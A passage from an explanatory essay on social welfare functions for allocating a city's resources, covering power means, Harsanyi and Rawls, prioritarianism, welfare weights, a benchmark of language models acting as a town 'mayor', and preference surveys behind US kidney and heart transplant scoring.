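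Even those further rules can't express the common view that small inequalities are tolerable but large ones are much worse. Suppose that, for two people, utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Without a fixed zero or unit, rescaling everybody's utilities in the same way can't change the ranking, so 10 and 10 must also be exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. In each case one person's gain is twice the other's loss, so a council can't require a proportionally larger gain to make up for a larger inequality.

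### Three households and the power mean

The power mean for people has the same form as the one for interests:

W_q = (average of u^q)^(1/q)

Here u is each person's utility, which must be positive. As before, q = 1 gives the average, q → 0 ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, and q → −∞ ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person alone. The product is often called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining.

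Suppose three schemes, A, B and C, give three households these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Household 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Household 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum | **18** | 15 | 17 |
| Product | 120 | 120 | **147** |
| Lowest | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Even if everyone agreed on all nine utilities, there would still be a case for each scheme, depending on the value of q. A comes first if q is above about 0.5, C if it is between about −0.95 and 0.5, and B if it is lower. A council could try to infer its own q from past decisions, but most councillors would find it easier to look at the three columns and say which they prefer.

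Changing the same numbers shows that the rules need different information. Adding 10 to every utility leaves A with the highest sum and B with the highest minimum, but A now also has the highest product (3,840 against 3,757 for C), so the product depends on where zero is. Adding 5 to only the first household's utilities leaves A with the highest sum but gives C the highest minimum, because comparing the worst-off requires comparable levels. Multiplying the first household's utilities by 10 gives B the highest sum but doesn't change how the product ranks the schemes. Unlike the sum, the product therefore doesn't need a common unit, as long as each household's zero is meaningful.

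Finding that zero is hard. The Treasury assumes that a life satisfaction of 1 is no better than death, which makes 1 a candidate, but few people would want a heating policy to depend on that assumption. The standard way to construct a scale with a true zero is to join objects together, as when we measure length by laying rods end to end. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, works out what would follow for social choice if welfare could be measured this way, though it is not obvious what joining two people's levels of welfare would mean.

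Comparisons between people can be useful without being exact. Roberts quotes Sen's remark that Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. In the example, households 1 and 2 are each one unit better off under C than under A, and household 3 is three units better off under A. A has the higher sum as long as no household's unit is worth more than 1.5 times another's. If the council is confident of that, it can choose A over C without settling the exact exchange rate. Otherwise it has to leave them unranked or guess.

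The choice of rule also affects how many people the city has to survey. A random sample of residents gives a decent estimate of the average, but a 10% sample will miss the worst-off resident nine times out of ten. A council that wants to maximise the minimum therefore has to search specifically for the worst-off residents.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. It has three premises:

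1. Each person chooses consistently between risky prospects, in the sense that one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.
2. Society's choices are consistent in the same sense.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

From these assumptions, Harsanyi proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant. If society also prefers any prospect that at least one person prefers and nobody else considers worse, the weights can all be positive.

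A coin toss shows how the proof works. Under one policy, heads gives two households utilities of 10 and 0, and tails gives them 0 and 10. Under another policy, both get 5 for certain. Each household expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so society must be indifferent as well. Since society values a gamble at the average of its possible results,

W(5, 5) = ½ W(10, 0) + ½ W(0, 10)

If the households count equally, the two terms on the right are the same, so an outcome of 10 and 0 is exactly as good as one of 5 and 5. The product (0 against 25) and the minimum (0 against 5) are inconsistent with this result because both rank 5 and 5 higher. Preferring 5 and 5 therefore requires rejecting at least one of the premises.

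The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi had another argument for those, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational observer would maximise expected utility, which here is society's average utility.

Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices under risk and need not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, for example, the sum of utilities favours the worse off and is not a sum of welfare. Harsanyi replied that the risks people are willing to take for something show how much it matters to them. This is plausible for some choices, but a person may also refuse a gamble because gambling makes them nervous.

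Sen also argued that society may reasonably care about the spread of utilities across people, just as an investor cares about the spread of returns. Harsanyi answered that this is true of money but not of utility, because an investor's utility function already includes their dislike of risk, so penalising the spread of utilities counts it twice. This reply works well for one person facing a gamble but is less convincing for two people, because the household with 0 gets nothing from its neighbour's 10.

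### Rawls and the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls's main objection to utilitarianism, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), was that it treats some people's losses and other people's gains as though they all belonged to one person. He also imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it, but denied that they would treat every place as equally likely. He argued that, with no basis for any probabilities and their whole lives at stake, they would make sure that the worst position was tolerable. Rawls concluded that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. He measured how well off people are by goods such as income and opportunities rather than by utility, so the minimum of utilities is an economist's adaptation of his principle.

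Harsanyi replied with the example of a person who has a dull, badly paid job in New York and is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there. The worst that can happen on the journey is a fatal crash, so someone who considers only the worst case would stay in New York. Harsanyi thought no sensible person would reason this way, even behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls answered that his principle was for the basic institutions of a society, not for small decisions.

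A heating budget is closer to a small decision. If the council maximises the minimum, it has to prefer utilities of 4, 5 and 6 to utilities of 3.99, 100 and 100, and in a real city it could spend the entire budget on one flat with an incurable damp problem. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a compromise that gives priority to everybody within a distance Δ of the worst-off person:

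W = (n − 1)Δ + sum over people of max(u − Δ, lowest u)

With Δ = 0 this is the sum of utilities, and with a very large Δ only the lowest utility matters. In the example, A wins if Δ is below 3 and B wins if it is above 3. Councillors may find Δ easier to discuss than q, because it is how far above the lowest utility a household can be and still count as disadvantaged. The drawback is that only the lowest utility among the disadvantaged affects the score, so slightly raising the second-poorest household's utility doesn't change it.

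Chen and Hooker also tried several rules on a German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit. They trained a model on 800 of them to predict who would repay, then divided a limited fund among the other 200, defining each person's utility as the loan multiplied by the chance of repayment. Maximising the sum of utilities gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested than younger ones. Maximising the product of utilities reduced the total amount lent but made the shares more equal, even though the program had no rule to protect the young. Because the loan requests were random numbers, the experiment shows how the formulas divide money but not how they would affect a bank's customers.

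### Giving priority without ignoring everyone else

Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1990s, lies between the sum and the minimum. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian adds up g(u), where g is a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, as does raising another from 9 to 16, although the second gain is more than twice as large. Power means with q below 1 rank outcomes this way.

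A prioritarian score never improves when someone becomes worse off and nobody gains, whereas a score that penalises the gap between districts can. It also addresses an example that Sen used against simply adding up utilities. Suppose a person with a disability gets half as much utility from any income as another person does. If utility rises with the logarithm of income and the two have €3,000 to share, the sum is highest when the disabled person gets €1,000 and the other gets €2,000. If the score gives strong enough priority to the worse off, it is highest when the disabled person gets the larger share.

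But prioritarianism conflicts with Harsanyi's premises even when only one person is involved. Suppose a tenant has a utility of 4, and a new boiler has an equal chance of raising it to 8 or, if it breaks down, lowering it to 1. The expected utility is 4.5, so the tenant wants the boiler. With square roots, the expected score is about 1.91, less than the 2 for keeping things as they are, so a prioritarian council that averages scores over the possible results would refuse. The council could instead average each person's possible utilities first and then apply g, but then it would not object to a lottery that is certain to leave someone destitute. Refusing a few good gambles seems the smaller problem for a council, because it can ask the tenant whether they want the boiler.

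### Rights that no sum may override

Suppose that publishing the names of households in arrears would shame enough of them into paying that every other resident would save a few cents. If interests are simply added up, the savings in a large enough city outweigh any finite harm to the people on the list. Giving extra weight to the worse off only raises the number of residents needed for this to happen. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off resident doesn't reliably prevent it either, because that resident may not be on the list.

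People who believe in rights would say that the council shouldn't be doing this calculation at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, limits on what anybody may do in pursuit of a goal. In an optimisation problem, such a right is a constraint and not a term in J, and it rules out publishing the names whatever the savings. The drawback, as with any constraint, is that the option stays forbidden even in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

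Sen showed that rights can conflict with unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* retells his story of two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody does, which he considers a waste.

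Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and that choice is his business, so society should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, and that choice is his business, so society should rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer that Prude read it than that Lewd does, and respecting this shared preference puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no procedure can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimity and give even two people the final say over one private matter each. Comparing utilities between the two men doesn't help, because the conflict follows from their rankings alone.

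One reply is that meddlesome preferences cause the conflict, which would disappear if each man cared only about his own reading. Similarly, Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on malice or envy from the sum. Another reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. A right to read a book is a freedom to act, and it doesn't require society to rank the results in any particular way. A council can apply this second view more easily, by leaving residents in charge of their own thermostats and optimising the pipes. Filtering preferences takes more judgement, because a resident who wants the neighbours to use less heat may be a busybody or may be worried about the climate.

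### How much more a euro counts for a poorer household

In practice, governments add up money using welfare weights that depend on income, and rarely compute anyone's utility. The weights usually come from an assumption about how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. The simplest assumption is that utility is the natural logarithm of income, u = ln(c). The value of one more euro is the slope of this curve, 1/c, so a euro counts twice as much for a household with half the income.

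For example, an extra €10 a month raises the utility of a household with €1,000 by ln(1,010/1,000) = 0.00995, and that of a household with €2,000 by ln(2,010/2,000) = 0.00499. The same calculation shows how much money redistribution can waste before it lowers total utility. Suppose a voucher scheme takes €100 from the richer household but delivers only €60 to the poorer one, because administration uses the other €40. The poorer household gains 0.058 and the richer one loses 0.051, so total utility still rises. If only €50 arrived, total utility would fall slightly.

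The Treasury calculated its weights for Riverside and Hillside in the same way, but raised the income ratio to the power of 1.3 instead of 1. This exponent, η, measures how quickly the value of extra money declines as income rises. The table shows the weights for several values of η, relative to a reference income such as the national median.

| η | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at a tenth of it |
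|---|---|---|
| 0 (a euro is a euro) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 2 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |

Modest disagreements about η matter little for households near the middle but a great deal for the poorest. With η = 2, a city would accept a scheme that wastes 98 of every 100 euros to deliver the other 2 to a household with a tenth of the reference income. Critics of welfare weights therefore say that governments should choose the most efficient projects and help the poor through taxes and benefits. This is a good argument when somebody makes those transfers, but a city council that can't set income tax may only be able to help the poor through the projects it chooses.

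The value of η can reflect how people's satisfaction rises more slowly as they get richer, which is a matter of evidence, or it can include an extra concern for the poor, which is a value judgement. These meanings are easy to confuse. If the council includes that concern in η and then ranks schemes by the product of utilities, it applies the concern twice. This is a sounder version of Harsanyi's complaint about double counting, and the council can avoid the problem by writing down which meaning it is using.

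### Language models as mayors

A city could also let a language model decide who gets what instead of using a formula. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models of that year would do it. The prompt made each model the mayor of a small town and told it to allocate the work in a big project "fairly and efficiently" among 12 team members. The members were smaller language models of very different ability, and the tasks were maths problems and research questions. Members earned a commission for each task they were given, whether or not they solved it. After each assignment, the mayor saw the members' records so far, and if a member failed, it could give the task to someone else.

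There were 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Efficiency was the number of solved tasks divided by the computing cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks per member, which is

Gini = average difference between two members' task counts / (2 × average task count)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everybody gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 if one member of a large group gets them all. The overall score was fairness times efficiency. Shi and colleagues also ran some simple rules for comparison:

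| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | **36.46** |
| Rule: choose among the members with the best returns | 0.250 | **122.19** | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

A model's popularity as a chatbot was a poor guide to its results. GPT-5-High, joint second on a well-known chat leaderboard, came last here, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, 25th on that leaderboard, came first. Both one-line rules in the table beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them.

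Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, sacrificing equality for output, but the figures don't quite support this. The most efficient model reached 69.46, little more than half of what the efficiency rule achieved, so the models produced a lot of inequality without much output in return. A better explanation is that the lower-ranked models tended to rely more than the top-ranked ones on the ability ratings they received at the start, which the study also found. As a result, they kept giving work to members who had high ratings but produced mediocre returns.

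The ranking also depends on the scoring formula, which the mayors never saw. If the score were fairness times efficiency squared, the efficiency rule would score more than twice as high as the fairness rule. The Gini coefficient here measures how unevenly assignments are spread among computer programs, which don't need the income. A model that treated the exercise as ordinary project management might divide heating vouchers among families differently.

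The evidence that the models' priorities are unstable is more worrying for a city. When Shi and colleagues limited nine models to one-sentence explanations, eight distributed the work less equally, while efficiency rose in five and fell in four. In a separate test with ten models, a prompt that threatened penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and cut efficiency by about 6 points. Whoever wrote the prompt for such a mayor would change the rate at which the city trades efficiency for fairness, possibly without noticing.

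## Asking people for the trade-offs: surveys, comparisons and organ allocation

A city can ask its residents which trade-offs they would make, so that the trade-offs don't depend on how somebody words a prompt. Most people can say which of two schemes they prefer, even though hardly anyone can put a value in euros on an hour without heat.

### From choices to weights

Suppose a survey shows residents two heating schemes, X and Y, and records which one each person picks. The standard model gives each scheme a value V and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the one with the higher value:

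P(choose X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(X) − V(Y))))

If the values are equal, X gets half of the answers. If X's value is higher by 1, it gets 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it gets 95%. Conversely, if 73% of the answers are X, the difference in value is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

To find the weights, the city writes V in terms of what the schemes do, here V = −(a × euros) − (b × hours without heat), and asks at least two questions (the answers are invented):

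- X costs 20 euros more than Y and avoids 4 hours without heat. 73% choose X, so 4b − 20a = 1.
- X costs 40 euros more than Y and avoids 4 hours. 50% choose X, so 4b − 40a = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20a = 1, so a is 0.05 and b is 0.5. The trade-off rate is therefore 10 euros per hour without heat. The model also predicts that only 27% would choose X if it cost 60 euros more, and the city can test that with a third question. Real surveys include many more questions than there are weights, so no weights fit all the answers exactly, and a computer looks for the ones that make the recorded answers most probable.

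Careless answers don't necessarily distort the rate. If distracted residents had split 62 to 38 on the first question and evenly on the second, a and b would both be half as large, and an hour would still be worth 10 euros. Disagreement is a bigger problem, because the 73% could mean that everybody leans towards X, or that 73% of residents are sure of X and 27% are sure of Y. In the second case, perhaps nobody in the city values an hour at 10 euros. To find out which is true, the city has to ask each person many questions.

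### A points system for kidneys

The most thorough attempt to build a public scoring formula from people's stated priorities comes from American organ transplantation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, has traditionally sorted patients into classes and ranked everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. In December 2018, its board approved a replacement called continuous distribution, an idea that *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* traces to the network's committee on geography. It gives each patient a composite score, a weighted sum like J except that higher is better. The network has allocated lungs by such a score since 9 March 2023, according to *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*.

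*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) sets out five goals for kidney allocation: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, fairness to patients who are biologically hard to match, access for particular groups, and efficient placement. Ten attributes represent these goals. Each attribute has a weight, which sets how many points are available, and a rating scale, which sets the share of those points a patient gets. The table gives the weights for A2 and D2, two of the four candidate policies.

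| Attribute | Rating scale | A2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | All or nothing, for patients who have lost or will soon lose access to dialysis | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Tissue match | 100% for no mismatch at the DR site, 70% for one, 0% for two | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Longevity | All or nothing, for the fifth of patients with the best expected survival when a kidney is in the best fifth | 0.055 | 0.042 |
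| Blood type | More for types with more patients per compatible donor | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Antibodies | Steep curve, with most of the rise for patients who can't accept over 99.9% of donors | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Earlier living donor | All or nothing | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Under 18 at registration | All or nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Earlier liver, heart or lung transplant | All or nothing | 0.032 | 0.032 |
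| Waiting time | 10% per year, with no ceiling | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Proximity | 100% within 50 nautical miles, 85% at 250, 25% at 500 | 0.079 | 0.059 |

Dividing one contribution to the score by another gives the trade-off rates, which are not obvious from the weights alone. Under A2, a year of waiting adds 0.0039 to the score, so the 0.100 that a child receives is worth about 26 years of waiting. A patient whose hospital is 500 nautical miles from the donor instead of 250 loses 60% of 0.079, which takes 12 years of waiting to make up under A2 and 7 under D2.

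Even specialists can misjudge these rates. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* objects that a perfect DR match earns one point and a year of waiting only 0.1, although the two affect the kidney's survival almost equally. Those points are ratings before weighting. Under the weights of the four candidate policies, a perfect match is worth between 2.4 and 5.9 years of waiting, rather than ten. The objection still applies, but it is much weaker under A2 than under D2.

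### What 431 people told the kidney committee

The OPTN's kidney committee first looked for weights using the analytic hierarchy process, the method in which Belton and Gear found rank reversal. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The method treats the ratings as ratios, so a 3 means three times as important. If a councillor rates outages 3 against bills, and bills 2 against the district gap, then outages should get a 6 against the gap, and the weights for outages, bills and the gap are in the ratio 6:2:1.

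People are rarely so consistent. Suppose the councillor gives outages only a 4 against the gap. One can multiply each attribute's three ratings (counting a 1 for the comparison with itself) and take the cube root, which gives 2.29 for outages, 0.87 for bills and 0.5 for the gap. Dividing each result by their total gives weights of 62.5%, 23.8% and 13.7%. The method assumes that a person who says "extremely" means nine times as much.

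Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the results for kidneys. Between January and March 2022, 431 people compared eight attributes, which makes 28 pairs. The exercise described most attributes as patients, such as "a candidate who has been waiting a long time (e.g., 10-15 years)". The overall preferences formed a single order with no cycles:

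1. a patient without access to dialysis
2. a patient who is extremely hard to match
3. a child and an earlier living donor, about equal
4. a patient with excellent expected survival
5. a patient who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. a patient who needs a kidney after a liver transplant
7. a patient a short drive from the donor's hospital

The weights varied between groups of respondents, so the overall result depends on how much each group counts. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 65% of participants, patients 10%, staff of the organisations that recover organs 8%, tissue-matching laboratories 6%, the general public 1%, and other professionals the rest. Pooling all the answers therefore gives hospital professionals the most influence. Larkin also gives a version in which the six groups count equally, but then about four members of the public count as much as 280 hospital professionals.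 Opinions also varied within each group, and many comparisons ended in a mild preference or a tie.

In many comments, respondents said their answer depended on the case. Several wanted distance to count for more when a kidney was of poor quality, because such kidneys tolerate long journeys badly. A plain weighted sum can't represent this, so the committee added modifiers that change some weights according to the donor. One respondent rejected the comparison between a child and an adult with excellent expected survival, since children would be expected to survive longer anyway. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, criticize the method in general on the same grounds, because it asks people to compare attributes with all else equal when those attributes are correlated in real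 patients.

### From priorities to simulated policies

The committee drafted weights from these answers, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients simulated four sets of them before anyone received a kidney under them (SRTR, 2022). Temple reports that in all four simulations the hardest-to-match patients got fewer transplants, although respondents had ranked such patients second. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then helped the committee design a much steeper curve for antibodies.

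Testing weights this way was slow, because simulating one year of transplants took more than six hours. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut this to about 15 seconds without changing the underlying model, and present results from 50,000 simulations. Run one after another, these would take less than nine days, compared with 34 years at six hours each.

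With that speed, the committee could state the results it wanted and let a computer search for the weights. The committee asked for as few waiting-list deaths and early transplant failures as possible, and for small gaps in transplant rates by blood type, geography, race and sex. Children, the hardest-to-match patients and patients with blood type B had to get at least as many transplants as under the current rules. A2 also kept the median distance a kidney travels at or below its current level. D2 allowed that distance to rise by 25% and patients with the best expected survival to get 3% fewer transplants.

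Survey respondents put urgency first, but the resulting formula gives it a weight of 0.096 and gives antibodies 0.400. This is probably because a patient who can accept only one donor in a thousand needs a lot of points to be near the top of the list whenever that donor turns up. A weight in the score is therefore whatever number produces the desired results, given who is on the list and which organs arrive, rather than a measure of how much people care about an attribute.

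The search still involved value judgements. Most of the limits used the current rules as a minimum, and participants in the public exercise hadn't been asked whether today's figures were good enough to serve as one.

### Where the kidney project stands

In September 2023, the OPTN's board added new aims, including less waste and fewer kidneys allocated out of sequence. The regional organisations that recover organs may skip the ranked list when they fear that an organ will spoil, and even the best ranking does little good for kidneys that bypass it. Mohan and colleagues, cited by Anagnostides and colleagues, found that out-of-sequence allocations rose from 2% of kidney allocations in 2020 to 18% in 2023.

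The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, then paused all new work on continuous distribution until the network dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. The order took effect on 1 July 2025 and is quoted in the kidney committee's minutes for that month (OPTN, 2025). One committee member objected that the network could do both at once. In November, the network still listed the kidney project as paused (OPTN, 2025), and the committee's December agenda did not include it (OPTN, 2025).

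The pause began after more than four years of design work, before any kidneys had been allocated using the new score, and the order set no end date. The rate of out-of-sequence allocation has since fallen from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, so the reason for the pause is now weaker. But an October 2026 paper on heart transplants still describes continuous distribution as in use for lungs and under consideration for hearts, and doesn't mention a kidney policy.

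### Asking about results instead of patients

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surveys ask the wrong question when they ask which patient should come first. Ranking patients is a means of achieving outcomes such as more years of life or fewer deaths on the waiting list. People can have firm views about these outcomes, but working out which ranking best achieves them should be left to a simulator. The weight of 0.400 on antibodies supports this argument, since no survey respondent could have guessed it.

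Zilberstein and colleagues therefore showed people two sets of yearly results for the whole country. In one example, under option A, patients gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart, 2,324 people died on the waiting list, and 626 patients from disadvantaged communities received hearts. Under option B, patients gained 10.4 years per heart and 1,632 people died waiting, but only 572 patients from disadvantaged communities received hearts. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call".

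Each answer rules out some weights. With only two goals, scaled from 0 to 1, life-years might have a weight of w and survival a weight of 1 − w. If option X is better by 0.2 on life-years and worse by 0.3 on survival, a person who chooses X must have 0.2w > 0.3(1 − w), so w is above 0.6. If they then turn down an option that is better by 0.1 on life-years and worse by 0.4 on survival, w is below 0.8. With six goals, the program picks questions that cut through the middle of the remaining weights. After 30 questions, it switches to a slower method that is certain to converge if the answers are consistent. In simulations with noisy answers, this combination had 30% less error than a rival method that needed about as few questions.

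The respondents were 26 people from academic communities. Each answered about 40 questions (from 17 to 74), then 10 more as a check. The weights fitted to each person predicted 75.8% of that person's check answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most misses were on close pairs, and agreement rises to 91.2% if the model is allowed an error of 0.1 in value. Thirteen people had also explained their choices in words. The best language model given those explanations got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the simple weighted sum on the same people.

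Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained a program to allocate hearts by those averages, using patient records from January to March 2019. They tested the program on records from the rest of that year. The table compares it with the current rules and with a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years.

| Result | Average weight | Current rules | Most years gained | Trained policy |
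|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
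| Score, as a share of the best possible | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

"Best possible" here means an allocation by someone who knew in advance which patients and hearts would arrive. The survey explains little of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95, because the simple rule of giving each heart to whoever would gain the most years of life reaches 0.92 without a survey. The elicited weights mostly added a higher transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups, with almost no loss in years of life. That improvement is worth having, but it is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests, and it comes from a simulation that scores the policy with the same weights used to train it.

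Some values are also hard to state as results. An earlier survey on heart allocation gave past living donors a weight of 13.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues think that for a fixed pool of patients the weight should be zero, though a positive one might encourage people to donate. Respondents in the kidney exercise also gave that reason, but some said that hospitals had promised donors the top of the list if they ever needed a kidney, and that breaking this promise would be bad faith. A list of national averages doesn't show whether such a promise was kept. A council that asks only about ends should first ask residents whether they object to any means, or feel bound by any, whatever the results.

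### Averaging people or letting their models vote

People's answers can also be combined by voting instead of averaging weights. In *WeBuildAI*, the food donation service described at the start, the output of each person's model counts as a vote. According to Das, the advantage is that people are more willing to support a rule they helped build than one engineers wrote for them.

Voting can also change the decision. Suppose three residents' models value avoiding an hour without heat at 2, 2 and 30 euros, and a scheme would avoid outages at 5 euros per hour. The average value is about 11 euros, so a cost function that uses it accepts the scheme. If the models vote, they reject it by two to one. Voting protects the first two residents from paying for a scheme they value at less than its price, but it ignores how strongly the third feels. When there are only two options, voting also gives the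 third resident nothing to gain by claiming 100 euros instead of 30. With three or more, cycles and the other difficulties that Arrow studied return.

### Rides to court

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, asked people to choose a point on a frontier. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to give clients free rides to court, because a client who misses a hearing may end up in jail. The obvious policy is to give rides to the clients whose chance of appearing rises most per dollar. But the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In a simulation based on the office's records with an $80,000 budget, this policy spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

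The proposed objective is

U(policy) = average value of the outcomes − Σ λ × |spending per person in a group − spending per person overall|

where the sum runs over the groups and λ sets how much value the office would give up to narrow the gap. With λ = 0 only outcomes such as appearances count, and with a very large λ spending must be equal.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans how to divide rides to court among the residents of an imaginary county. Half of the residents were Black and half white, and the Black residents lived further from the court. A graphic showed how many people would avoid jail under different divisions of the rides. The vast majority of participants accepted fewer court appearances overall to give more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within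 each party.

These answers don't yield a λ for the formula, because the survey asked about rides and the formula measures spending. If a ride costs $10 for white clients and $20 for Black clients, an equal number of rides means that two-thirds of the money goes to Black clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked about rides to keep the question simple, and say that their method can also handle preferences about rides. But some respondents wanted Black clients to get more than half of the rides. A penalty on any gap between the groups can't represent that view at any λ if the only other term in the formula counts appearances. The survey is better evidence that people will trade efficiency for equality than of the rate at which they will do so.

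### How the question shapes the answer

Four days into the kidney exercise, the organisers reworded one option. They now told participants to assume that the alternative to a "very nearby" patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Earlier participants may have pictured a two-hour drive. This is the same problem as asking for weights without giving ranges, and it has the same remedy, which is to state both ends of the comparison from the start.

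The order of the options and the units used to describe them can also affect people's answers. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed half of their respondents the options in ascending order and half in descending order, in case people favoured whatever came first. Zilberstein and colleagues gave each result both as a rate and as a yearly number, since 13.8 percentage points of survival and 692 deaths may strike people very differently. Neither precaution removes the effect of framing, but trying two versions of a question can show a city how much the answers vary. If one version gives a rate of 5 euros per hour and the other gives 15, the city learns not to rely on the average of 10.

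People also contradict themselves. Any survey could easily include check questions, like those in the heart study, to find out how often. When an answer differs from what the formula predicts, the person's answers may be unstable or the formula may be wrong. Repeating a few identical questions later would help to show which. The council most needs to know whether the same scheme still wins when the weights vary within the margin of error.

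### Whose answers, and are they honest?

In the 1960s, when dialysis was scarce, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get it. Das recalls that the "God committee", as it became known, gave heavy weight to social worth, especially economic status. A method that learned weights from the committee's decisions would have reproduced that emphasis.

Modern samples have less dramatic faults. The 26 academics in the heart study aren't representative of the public, and the results excluded people who gave up partway, after eight questions on average. In the kidney exercise, excellent expected survival counted for more than a wait of 10 to 15 years. Yet *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* (2025) reports that patients favour waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life. Patients made up a tenth of the kidney exercise's sample, so it could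 easily have missed their preferences. A random sample of the public would fix the imbalance between professions but include hardly any patients, so an organiser has to decide openly how much the people directly affected should count.

Those people also have reasons to slant their answers. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a small rural hospital gains if organs travel further, while an urban one gains if they stay close. Patients gain if their own characteristics earn more points, and hospitals will favour whichever survival measure, one-year or five-year, makes them look better. Hospitals can also change the measurements by choosing treatments that make a patient count as more urgent. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem cannot be fully solved, because every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a false answer when there are three or more possible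 outcomes.

In a small survey, one person can change the average a lot. The 26 respondents gave distance a mean weight of 0.04. If one respondent who gave it 0.04 had instead put all of their weight on it, the mean would have nearly doubled, to about 0.077. The median is less sensitive to a response like this, and capping the influence of any one hospital also limits the effect.

Anagnostides and colleagues identify incentives to lie but give no evidence that anyone did, and lying is hard to detect from the answers alone. One participant in the kidney exercise favoured patients who are hard to match and said they were one themselves. This preference could reflect self-interest or knowledge that the other participants lacked. Asking about national results makes it somewhat harder for participants to see which answer would help them, although a rural surgeon will still see that a line about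 miles travelled is relevant to their own work.

### Discussion before the survey

Some disagreements about weights come from disagreements about facts. One participant in the kidney exercise wrote that long-waiting patients should have a clear preference over nearby ones if planes could get a kidney almost anywhere in time, and that if planes couldn't, the transport needed fixing. An expert could have explained what planes can do before the survey, so that the participant's rating reflected their values instead of a guess about flights.

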